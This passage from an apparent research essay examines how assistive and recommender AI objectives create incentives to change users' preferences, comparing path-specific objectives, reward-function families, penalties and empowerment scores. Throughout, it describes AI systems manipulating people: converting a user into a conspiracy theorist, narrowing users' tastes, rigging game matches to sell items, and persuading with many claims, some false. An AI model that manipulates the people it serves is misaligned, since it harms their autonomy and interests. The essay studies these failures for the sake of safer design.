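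Heitzig and Potham recognize that a system's predictions about people can change the people it is predicting. They suggest that counterfactual queries might help, where the model predicts what people would do in a situation other than the one the prediction brings about. They don't develop this suggestion into an objective, but the full cut uses a query of this kind.

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* would be the hardest to adapt. It learns directly from people's actions and has no separate model of the person, so there is nowhere to insert Z_d₀. If the assistant has changed someone's habits, the networks learn from data about the changed person.

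The researchers could train the networks only on people whom the assistant had never influenced, then freeze the networks. But those people would have lived with the cupboard locked, so the networks would have no data on what anyone does when it is open. To score the open cupboard for an unchanged person, the designer needs a model of how that person would behave in a situation they have never faced. Myers and colleagues turned to empowerment partly to avoid modelling what people want. The full cut doesn't require that either, but it does require a model of how people choose.

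## Which model of the person to hold fixed

To compute the full cut, the designer needs to know what the person's preferences, habits and beliefs were at some starting point, how these would have changed if the assistant had taken the default action, and what the person would then do in any surroundings the assistant might create. Farquhar and colleagues add that the default must not depend on the policy the agent is still learning. Otherwise, the objective would change whenever the agent improved, and the usual proofs that training settles on a best policy wouldn't apply.

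A record of one person's dinners can't show what they would cook if the cupboard were open, but records of other people's dinners might. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* sketches a method that pools data from many people. The method assumes that different people can be in the same cognitive state, and that these states change in the same way in everyone. To estimate how often our cook would make risotto with the cupboard open, the designer would look for people with the same habits who have always had the key.

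The sketch also assumes that someone can observe which state each person is in, which Farquhar and colleagues list as a difficulty, especially for beliefs. A snapshot of a person also captures things the designer doesn't want, because existing methods of learning preferences pick up hunger, temptation and mistakes. They might infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. A snapshot taken just before lunch may keep the person's hunger in the fixed model for years.

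### Four defaults

Suppose the assistant is choosing an action at time t and needs a value for the internal state n steps later. Farquhar and colleagues offer these ways to supply one:

| Default | Internal state used for time t + n | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| The state now | zₜ | The state will change little over the period the score covers |
| The initial state | z₀ | Someone recorded it, and it has changed little since |
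| A rule for natural drift | A draw from p̂(zₜ₊ₙ given zₜ and sₜ) | We know how such states usually change |
| The state under a trusted policy | A draw from p(zₜ₊ₙ given zₜ and sₜ) when a trusted policy chooses the actions | We can simulate the person and their surroundings well |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and the others substitutes for when a full simulation is impossible. Using the agent's own policy in place of the trusted one restores the ordinary objective, with its incentive to change the person.

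The reluctant villager from the earlier example has four kinds of job to choose from at home, sixteen in the city, and a 10% chance of moving. Each month the assistant can pay for either a bus to the next village, which would double the kinds of job within reach of home, or a rail pass, which would double those within reach of a flat in the city. Doubling adds 1 bit of channel capacity, but the bus only helps if the villager stays and the rail pass only helps if they move. The bus is therefore worth 0.9 bits on average and the rail pass 0.1. The assistant will switch to the rail pass if its model puts the chance of moving above 50%.

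Without the assistant, the person would become half a percentage point more willing to move each month, as friends leave the village. The assistant also brings a city newspaper with the shopping because the person likes the crossword. The job advertisements in it add another two points a month. Under the full cut, the assistant gets no credit for this effect. After two years, the person's real chance of moving is 70%.

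| Default after two years | Chance of moving used in the score | Value of the bus (bits) | Value of the rail pass (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state now | 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The initial state | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Natural drift since the first day | 22% | 0.78 | 0.22 |

An assistant that starts from the present state at every step lets accidental changes accumulate. Each month's two-point change was a side effect when it occurred, but a month later the assistant took it as a given part of the person. The formulas for natural drift and the trusted policy have the same weakness, because both start from zₜ and so would also use about 70%. Starting from the present state also let Farquhar and colleagues' agent take the short way to the ice cream after accidentally knocking someone into the river.

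Using the initial state has the opposite fault. Suppose there was no newspaper, and the person became more willing to move because they fell in love with someone in the city. An assistant that still uses 10% will keep paying for the bus.

Running the natural drift forward from the first day, as in the last row, includes the departing friends and excludes the newspaper. But it would also miss the romance, unless the simulation happened to predict it. The designer can't tell how much of the change came from the assistant, because they see only that the person's chance of moving is now 70%. A simulation that started two years ago will also resemble the person's present life less and less. Farquhar and colleagues make this criticism of context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users. They say it works poorly over many steps because its comparison worlds diverge after the start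 instead of being matched to each new decision.

A trusted policy has some influence on people. In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues used a policy that picked articles at random, but users still had to read something. (Computing the score added less than 15% to training time for each default they tried.) If a company used last year's assistant as its trusted policy, whatever that assistant did to people would count as natural.

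### Rewards that change

Work on changing preferences has examined the same choice in more detail, with rewards in place of options. The standard model of a system that learns from rewards is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* replaces the one reward function with a family of them to make a Dynamic Reward MDP:

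R_θ(s, a, s′), with one function for each cognitive state θ

Here θ covers anything in the person's head that affects how they evaluate events, so it corresponds closely to the internal state Z. The system's action can change θ as well as s. The person may then evaluate the same event differently depending on θ, and the model doesn't determine which evaluation should count.

The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Its main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the system stops showing them.

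| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual evaluation | 10 | −100 |
| His evaluation as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. It loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

Most people would say that the usual Bob is right. But the paper gives another example with the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. At first she hates being nudged, but once she has energy, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with Diana's changed self, or at least hesitate. No formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can treat Bob and Diana differently,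 so a designer who wants different answers has to use something else as well.

### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives that differ mainly in whose evaluation they use. Its third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, distinguishes several of them. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it, and his own evaluation will be −10 at every step.

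| Objective | Evaluation used at each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Has him write until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Has him write |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Has him write |
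| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Has him write |
| Privileged reward | One the designer has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

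The final-reward system stops at the last step because Derek then gets his ambition back and looks back on all that poetry with approval.

Myopic reward keeps a system from changing someone now for a later gain, but it doesn't prevent influence that raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today and loses the reader's trust tomorrow. A longer horizon removes the reason for clickbait but makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. The paper proves a version of this for worlds with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second can't return to the first. If the best long-run average reward is higher in the second state than in the first, optimizing a real-time objective over a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

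Two rows of the table correspond to path-specific objectives. Initial reward uses the state on the first day. Natural shifts reward uses the state under a policy of inaction, counted from the first day, and the paper lists Farquhar and colleagues' work as an example of it:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Using the initial reward protects Bob only if he was his usual self when the system learned his preferences. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to stop believing them, it will convert him again, regardless of what he now wants. The paper calls this lock-in.

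Derek's case is odder because the system drives him away from the preferences it is trying to satisfy. It uses the preferences he had when he wanted to write, so it encourages him to write, and his later misery doesn't affect the score. Natural shifts reward gives the same result because Derek, left alone, would have gone on wanting to be a poet. His misery is a side effect of getting what he asked for, and neither objective rewards the system for the change in his preferences, so Proposition 1 holds throughout.

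The paper also works out what happens when the system makes a new plan at every step, starting from the person's current state. Suppose Bob has become a conspiracy theorist by accident and the system uses natural shifts reward. The first step of the plan uses his present evaluation, and the later steps use the evaluations of the usual Bob he would revert to. The best plan is to show him conspiracy theories today and stop tomorrow. But what the system shows him today keeps him a conspiracy theorist, so the next day's plan is again to stop tomorrow, and he never gets better.

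Using his current state works better for Derek. An assistant that consults only his present preferences stops encouraging him to write once he hates it, though it will start again if his ambition returns. But the same approach traps Bob. Using each person's state on the first day would let Bob recover, but it would also keep Derek writing. A general-purpose assistant will have users like both of them.

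### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either choice. The system also never has to compare how strongly different selves feel.

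The problem is that inaction is always permitted and is often the only permitted policy, as it is for Bob, Derek and Diana. When Diana is tired, she vetoes every nudge, even if she would be grateful for it an hour later.

The veto also extends to selves that will probably never exist. A cognitive state is reachable if some policy would produce it with nonzero probability, even a policy that nobody would want the system to follow. An assistant that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist must therefore get the conspiracy theorist's approval for everything it does, even if it would never convert him. The more persuasive an assistant is, the more selves have a veto and the less it may do. The paper acknowledges that the rule is very conservative, and suggests that if it permits only inaction, we might ask whether to build the system at all.

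### Scoring options in place of rewards

An empowering assistant counts what people can do, so some of these objections carry over to it and others don't.

Derek does better under channel capacity than under initial reward. An assistant maximizing initial reward pushes him to write, because that objective rewards the writing itself. Channel capacity rewards giving him a desk and free evenings, which he can use for poetry or anything else, and he can stop writing when he starts to hate it. With the full cut, the assistant might still spend money on contacts with publishers that only the ambitious Derek would use. That would be a waste, but it would harm him much less than years of a life he can't stand.

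Another objection to real-time reward is that maximizing it can go against the wishes of every version of the person. Suppose the original person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person rates them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but the system influences the person anyway, because the changed person rates influence at 20 and the original rates inaction at only 5. An assistant with the ordinary empowerment objective does much the same when it talks the cook out of nearly always making pasta, since a person with varied habits scores higher in the same kitchen.

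The veto, however, stops working. Channel capacity gives a set of surroundings the same score whatever the person wants. If we used that score as the reward function of each possible self, all the selves would agree about everything and the problem would no longer count as ambiguous. They would all "endorse" a month of telling the villager how dull the village is, because it raises the average score. If the villager loathed the city, that would not count against their job prospects there. Requiring every self's approval is useful only if the score reflects what the selves approve of, and empowerment measures are designed to exclude that.

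The full cut removes the reward for persuasion, but the designer must then decide which self's behaviour to predict. In the example of the bus and the rail pass, all the villager's possible selves agree about how many jobs each place offers, but the assistant still can't choose between the two purchases without deciding which self's chance of moving to use.

Lock-in carries over most clearly for effective empowerment. Suppose that when the designer recorded a person's habits, the person smoked after dinner on half of all evenings, but they have since quit. For the person in the model, having cigarettes in the house allows both smoking and not smoking, which is worth 1 bit an evening. For the actual person, who no longer smokes, it is worth nothing. An assistant that uses the initial state will therefore keep buying cigarettes, which might well restart the habit, even though the assistant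 has no incentive to restart it.

Using the present state solves this problem for effective empowerment but makes no difference to channel capacity, which counts cigarettes as an option for both smokers and non-smokers.

### When the model has learned from influenced people

All four defaults assume that the model of the person is independent of the assistant's influence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail even when the causal influence diagram looks safe. Sebastian Farquhar and Tom Everitt, who helped develop the method, are among the paper's co-authors.

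"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Its simplest example is a mouse on slippery ice with cheese usually to its right. If we moved the cheese to the left and gave the mouse time to learn, it would go left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water isn't an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

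To represent this, Kenton and colleagues add a second node to the diagram for each variable, called its mechanism, which stands for the rule that determines the variable. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule would change the second. For example, an arrow runs from the rule for where the cheese is to the rule the mouse follows. Ordinary causal influence diagrams don't have these arrows.

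They then apply this to the recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which is scored on predicted clicks. In the ordinary diagram, no arrow runs from the user's influenced opinions to the score. But suppose the company built the prediction model from past data on what users clicked. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, and so would the model built from it and the policy the system learns. A chain of arrows therefore runs from the rule for how opinions change, through the rule for the score, to the rule for the decision. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system can then influence the user in a goal-directed way, although the ordinary diagram shows no incentive.

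The kitchen example shows how this could happen to an empowering assistant. Suppose the designer trains a model to predict dinners from the person's original habits and what the assistant has just done, using data from other households that already have assistants. In these households, people who began by cooking pasta on 85% of evenings chose each dish equally often after an assistant talked to them about dinner. The model learns this pattern and predicts 0.85 bits of effective empowerment if the assistant says nothing and 2 bits if it talks.

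The assistant gains 1.15 bits by persuading the person, because this model has learned the effect of persuasion as if it were a direct effect of talking. If people were immune to persuasion, the data would show 0.85 bits in both cases and the assistant would have no reason to talk. The designer may still believe that the model holds the person fixed, because it takes only the person's original habits as input and no arrow runs from their changed tastes to the score.

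This isn't a counterexample to Proposition 1, which requires a substitute for Z that doesn't depend on the action. Kenton and colleagues say that Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different procedure, which Farquhar and colleagues describe in more detail, but object that the same diagram fits both the safe procedure and the unsafe one. Designers are also quite likely to choose the unsafe procedure, because training on past behaviour is the obvious way to build such a model.

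Their remedy is to trust the graphical criterion only when no mechanism except those of the decisions has an incoming arrow. Read strictly, this rules out any score that uses a model learned from people. For example, if people liked risotto more, the data would show it, and the value of an open cupboard would change. We want the score to depend on how people use their options, but not on how their minds respond to the assistant. Kenton and colleagues leave open whether an extension of the graphical method could distinguish these cases.

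The designer can at least keep the assistant's words out of the model's inputs. Suppose the model predicts dinners only from the person's original habits and whether the cupboard is open, but the assistant also praised risotto in every household in the data. People in those households make risotto on 10% of evenings, but would have made it on 1% without the praise. The model then assigns the open cupboard a value of 0.44 bits, when the correct value is 0.08. The assistant may waste effort on cupboards, but it gains nothing by praising risotto, because the praise doesn't change the model's prediction.

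### Retraining

If the designer never updates the model, the assistant ends up buying cigarettes for a non-smoker. Updating it from the person's current behaviour amounts to starting again from the present, but less often. In the village example, an assistant that uses the current state switches to the rail pass in month 17, the first month in which the chance of moving exceeds 50%. If the designer instead updates the model every six months, the assistant uses a chance of 25%, then 40%, then 55%, and switches in month 18.

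People may also confirm the changes when asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that regular retraining wouldn't necessarily free Bob, because as a conspiracy theorist he would tell the designers he wanted to keep seeing conspiracy theories.

Repeated training can also bring back an incentive that is absent from each round. Kenton and colleagues observe that simple systems often get their goals from the process that creates them. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, a trained policy may be frozen while the process that trains it keeps adapting.

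Suppose a recommender picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It doesn't plan ahead, but after each round engineers retrain the predictor on what viewers did. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that this loop is a form of reinforcement learning, and that with accurate enough predictions it would converge on the policy that a system planning for the whole session would choose. Real recommenders have noisy predictions and changing audiences, and nobody knows how much these weaken the effect.

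The same could happen to an assistant whose model predicts a person's empowerment next year from the assistant's actions. The assistant follows a frozen model within each round, but the model is retrained between rounds. If persuasion tends to precede high empowerment scores, each retraining makes the model better at predicting high scores from persuasion, and the next assistant persuades more.

One precaution is to retrain only on people who have never had an assistant. Their behaviour would show how preferences drift without the newspaper's effect. This gives a general rule for natural drift but not a model of the individual, because it wouldn't show that a particular villager had fallen in love. The precaution also becomes harder to apply as assistants spread, because the remaining people without one may be unusual, and their friends and neighbours will have assistants too.

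Recorded data avoid the problem for a single round of training. The coding assistant Empower learns from finished programs, which it can't change. In the published experiments, however, the "person" held fixed was a language model.

A second round could go differently if the new training data included programs written with Empower's help. Empower ends a suggestion before the combined probability of its tokens falls below 1/16. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the suggestion can run to 26 tokens. If programmers get used to the assistant's style and their shared code becomes more predictable, at 0.95 per token, the limit rises to 54 tokens. The next assistant would then learn to write about twice as much before handing over to the programmer. These probabilities are invented, and programmers might well react by writing less predictable code. But this loop could occur even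 if the assistant had no incentive to change anyone's habits.

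## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

Proposition 1 shows that a path-specific assistant gains nothing by changing the person it works for, but the assistant may still change them as a side effect. People adapt to whatever is around them, including a helper who repairs the stove and brings the shopping. The assistant is therefore safe only if the person's mind is stable enough that unintended changes are unlikely to do harm.

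Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet. Removing an assistant's incentive to influence a person's mind protects a mind that is stable in this sense. It does much less for a mind that is easily changed by accident, as a sandcastle can be flattened by someone who doesn't notice it.

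A single harmful side effect shows that a state is unstable, but showing that a state is stable is much harder, and Farquhar and colleagues call it an open challenge. If deliberate action can damage something, an agent that took the same action for another reason would do the same damage. Stability therefore depends on what agents tend to do, which makes it an empirical question and a matter of degree.

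### Recommenders with no reason to change anyone

The recommendation experiment in the same paper shows what happens when the state is unstable. It simulates 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose an article for each visiting user, who clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type. Clicks make users more loyal, and users become slightly more interested in whatever type of article the network shows them, whether or not they click.

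The networks learn from the results, and every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. Left alone, this process gradually encourages predictable users to visit and to develop even more predictable tastes. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which networks survive so that it no longer depended on changes the networks had made to users' preferences. They tried three substitutes for the changed preferences: users' original preferences, the preferences users would have developed with a random recommender, and a simple rule in which each user's favourite type gains a little at every step. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

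All three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the one based on a random recommender did slightly better than the others. The recommendations were about as accurate as before. Loyalty also changed at about the same rate, which the researchers intended because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

But preferences kept drifting. Some drift was unavoidable even when the recommender chose articles at random and learned nothing, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see and always have to see something. Accuracy increases the drift, because a recommender that has identified a user's favourite among the 10 types can show it every time, ten times as often as a random recommender would, which strengthens the user's preference for it over the rest. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed learning and drift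 at first, but then improved accuracy and ended up causing more drift.

Real readers don't become fonder of every subject they are shown, so we can't use the experiment to judge how stable people's preferences are. It does show that a designer can remove the incentive and still get a slower version of the outcome they were worried about.

### When help and influence come together

A side effect is more worrying if it pushes everyone the same way. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables act as "proxies" for one another, because an incentive to control one may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control the other. Their paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, is an earlier version of the one that defined instrumental control incentives.

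Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content, judged by their present views, would also radicalize them. A recommender scored on those views would always choose that content. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects incentivized side-effects and leave them to future work. Carey's concept of an impact incentive covers the same cases.

An empowering assistant could easily be in this position. Take the version of the full cut that seemed best for a kitchen, which measures goal-attainment power for someone who has their old tastes, habits and recipes but knows what is now available. The person can cook four dishes. The assistant can either stock ingredients and instructions for four more, or subscribe to a delivery service that offers six dishes the person doesn't cook. Someone with the extra ingredients keeps cooking. Someone with the delivery service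 gradually stops, and within a year they have forgotten all four of their recipes. (These figures are invented.)

| What the assistant provides | Dishes counted by the full cut | Score (bits) | Dishes the person can really get after a year | Real power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ingredients | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Delivery service | 10 | 3.32 | 6 | 2.58 |

The assistant chooses the delivery service because its score is calculated for a person who still remembers how to cook. Under the ordinary objective, it would have chosen the ingredients, because that objective takes the forgotten recipes into account. So the full cut removes the assistant's reason to preserve what the person knows, along with its reason to manipulate them. It likewise removed the assistant's reason to preserve the cook's confidence when rearranging the cupboards.

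If the services with the longest menus are also the ones that most thoroughly replace cooking, an assistant that looks for long menus will choose much as it would if it were trying to make people forget how to cook, even though it isn't. If a company puts the same assistant in a million kitchens, the loss of cooking skills won't average out across households.

Having other options would help if some of them had no such effect. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* makes a similar point about recommenders. If every post the system could show would change the user's opinion of something, the user's opinions will change however the system chooses.

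### When the model can't separate them

In the delivery example, the score is correct for the imaginary person it describes. *Counterfactual control incentives* is mainly about a different failure, in which the model describes the imaginary person inaccurately.

In the essay's example, an AI picks players' opponents in a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. A longsword and a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace Of Doom are equally good, but the mace costs more. The system can match a new player against a stronger opponent carrying either one. A player who loses to the mace decides it must be better and buys it. (The essay cites a patent for matching players this way.) To remove the incentive, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the player still ranked the two weapons equally.

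This works if the match changes only the ranking. But a player who faces the mace also starts to learn how to use one, and the designer hasn't held that knowledge fixed. The system must therefore predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still thought it no better than a sword. No such player appears in its data, because everyone who faced the mace changed in both ways. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

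- Players buy the weapon they rank highest. The imaginary player then buys the cheaper longsword, and the system has no reason to show them the mace.
- Players buy the weapon they know how to use. The imaginary player then buys the mace, and the system behaves exactly as it did before the designer intervened.

More data might include a few players who learned about the mace without overrating it, but they would probably be unusual. The essay's hypothetical example is an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of every player on this artist.

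The researchers criticized in the essay replied beneath it, agreeing that an agent may still influence a variable as a side effect. They said they had started using "instrumental control incentive" instead of "control incentive" partly to distinguish such an incentive from a side effect. One objection in reply was that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act as though it were deliberately manipulating the variable. That seems right for the mace. The objective doesn't reward changing the player's ranking, but under the second explanation it rewards the match that changes it.

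In the equivalent kitchen example, suppose assistants in other households have introduced people to risotto in two ways. Some left a recipe card, and people learned roughly how to make risotto and made it on 1% of evenings. Others cooked it for people, served it with good wine, and explained every step. Those people learned exactly how to make it, came to love it, and made it on 10% of evenings. The designer wants to credit the assistant for what people learn while holding their tastes fixed.

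Suppose, as before, that our cook would make risotto instead of pasta. If the model attributes the difference to taste, the dinner raises the cook's effective empowerment from 0.85 to 0.93 bits, the same as the card would. If the model attributes the difference to knowledge, the dinner raises effective empowerment to 1.29 bits, and the assistant brings the wine. The data can't show which is right, since nobody had the full lesson without the change in taste. Keeping the assistant's words out of the model's inputs doesn't help, because the person's knowledge carries the same information. Goal-attainment power avoids this particular mistake because it doesn't depend on how often someone wants risotto.

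The commenter who made the point about recommenders also suggested holding the player's knowledge fixed. The designer can do the same for every other variable that causes trouble, but each variable held fixed makes the system worse at increasing sales, and the commenter pointed out that choosing opponents at random would be less work. A game could still work with random opponents, but an assistant that gets no reward for anything people learn is the same as the assistant under the literal full cut, which had no reason to unlock a cupboard.

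The essay also mentions a kind of counterfactual that avoids the difficulty, one based on a future random event that is independent of everything the system does now. A person's tastes are not independent of what the system does, especially when the assistant has been cooking for them.

### Penalizing the change itself

A designer could instead predict how much an assistant would change people and penalize it accordingly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try this with recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They observe that systems prevented from reasoning about manipulation, including those of Farquhar and colleagues, can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

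Their method starts with a list of "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that the designer is willing to trust. They use two: no change from the user's original preferences, and whatever change would occur if the user saw random recommendations. The penalized recommender maximizes

Σₜ [ r(xₜ, uₜ) + r(xₜ, u₀) + r(xₜ, vₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, and r measures how well it suits a given set of preferences. The user's preferences are uₜ at that step and u₀ originally, while vₜ are the preferences they would have had at step t if recommendations had been random. The objective is equivalent to tripling the ordinary score and subtracting two penalties. Each penalty is the gap between how much the actual user values an item and how much a safe version of the user, with preferences u₀ or vₜ, would value it.

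In the simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle. Users tend to adopt preferences that the content they expect to see will satisfy. In some directions they also choose more consistently, which allows a recommender to get more engagement from them, so there is something to gain by moving users there. The table gives average totals over 10 steps, as judged by each set of preferences. (The last column differs slightly from the sum of the others because of rounding.)

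| Recommender | Actual preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for the long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans for the long run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender drove users' preferences into one small region. By the end, users were happily choosing items they would have found worthless at the start. The one-step recommender ignores the future, so it has no incentive to change users' preferences for later gain. It still moved them in the same direction, though less far.

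The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts. The rise in the total from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that total. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is a larger drop than the paper suggests by calling it slight. This left engagement lower than even the unpenalized one-step recommender's.

A penalty can block unintended harmful changes that a path-specific objective permits. In the delivery example, any penalty above 0.32 bits for forgetting the recipes would make the assistant choose the ingredients. The full cut can't do this, because it leaves out what happens to the real person's memory.

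A penalty achieves this by giving the agent a stake in what the person prefers. In the formula, the second and third terms resemble the scoring-only cut, since they use unchanged preferences to judge items that the changed user picks. The recommender does better if users keep picking what they would originally have liked. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody wants a system that actively tries to keep preferences static, and they combine several terms partly to avoid building one, but some incentive to do so remains. If a friend introduces our cook to Thai food, an assistant that is penalized when the cook's tastes depart from the original ones has a reason to talk them back into pasta, while a path-specific assistant would leave them alone.

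Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will also apply to some harmless changes. The penalty does not take into account whether the person would welcome a change.

The two methods also depend differently on the model of the person. A path-specific objective removes the incentive even if the default state is estimated poorly, whereas a penalty works only if the designer can predict the change. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated histories. It ranked the policies correctly, but it greatly overestimated the recommender that manipulated people, which is the one a designer most needs to catch. This long-run recommender, trained inside the model without the penalty, had an estimated total of 7.17 and a true total of 3.36. With the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52.

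Carroll and colleagues also propose using the prediction outside the objective, before deployment, to compare the effects of different systems and flag any that depart from the safe shifts. An assistant trained on the full cut could go through the same check. It would have no incentive to hold people's tastes in place, and the designer would have some chance of noticing if it was likely to make people forget how to cook.

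### Are political beliefs stable?

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a person's political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and face influences that pull them in many directions. They expect it to be more reasonable to assume stability for things that already withstand competitive pressure. This was a hypothesis in 2022, and there is now much better evidence about persuasion by AI.

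Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3. Of the people who started out opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

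In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the neutral chat, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

These results show that political attitudes are manipulable, which Farquhar and colleagues already assumed. They don't directly test stability, because the researchers instructed every AI persuader to persuade. A test of stability would need AI systems that discussed the same policies for some other purpose, such as helping people write a letter, and a measure of how far opinions moved anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other studies in which chatbots shifted political views, including one in which nobody had prompted the chatbots to persuade.

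What made the AI persuasive is relevant to both questions, though. When limited to messages of human length at human typing speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. An assistant can make many claims without trying to persuade anyone. If someone asks it to explain a housing policy and it answers with thirty facts, most of which happen to favour one side, the effect could be similar.

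The results also cast doubt on critical thinking as a safeguard. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

More encouragingly, when the researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About 4.5 months after the fourth experiment, they found no lasting effect on donations. Most of the change wore off even though the AI had been trying to cause it, so an accidental change from one conversation would probably wear off too.

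But people talk to an assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The argument from competing influences is also weaker if millions of people use the same few assistants, because the side effects would then tend to push people in the same direction.

People's political beliefs may withstand an empowering assistant's influence better than their everyday habits do. Parties and newspapers have long competed for votes, so political beliefs have already had to withstand some pressure. There has been far less competition over whether people check their own cupboards or remember how to make soup, so the argument gives little reason to expect those habits to survive an assistant that takes care of dinner every evening.

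## Telling help from influence

An assistant that can make someone forget how to cook could also teach them. Teachers, doctors and friends do much of their good by changing people's minds, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An objective that ignores every change in the mind seems to rule this out. The objection has three premises:

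1. Much help works by changing what a person believes, wants or habitually does.
2. A path-specific objective that protects the internal state gives no credit for effects that pass through it.
3. An assistant has no reason to do what earns it no credit.

If all three are true, an assistant with this objective has no reason to teach, warn or advise anyone.

### Four cases

We can test the premises on four people, using invented figures. The first three cases use goal-attainment power with ζ = 2, and the last uses channel capacity.

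- A woman has just moved abroad. She can get four things done in her own language and could get sixteen done in the local one, so lessons would raise her power from 2 bits to 4.
- A man is about to light his stove and doesn't know that gas is leaking. If the assistant warns him, he leaves and keeps his 2 bits. Otherwise he ends up in a hospital bed with 0.
- A smoker has asked for help to stop. On 80% of evenings she lights a cigarette out of habit, whatever she had meant to do. Her power is log₂(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.06 bits, and without the habit it would be 1 bit.
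- The villager from the earlier example is content at home. A month of talk about how dull the village is would raise the average score from 2.2 bits to 3.4.

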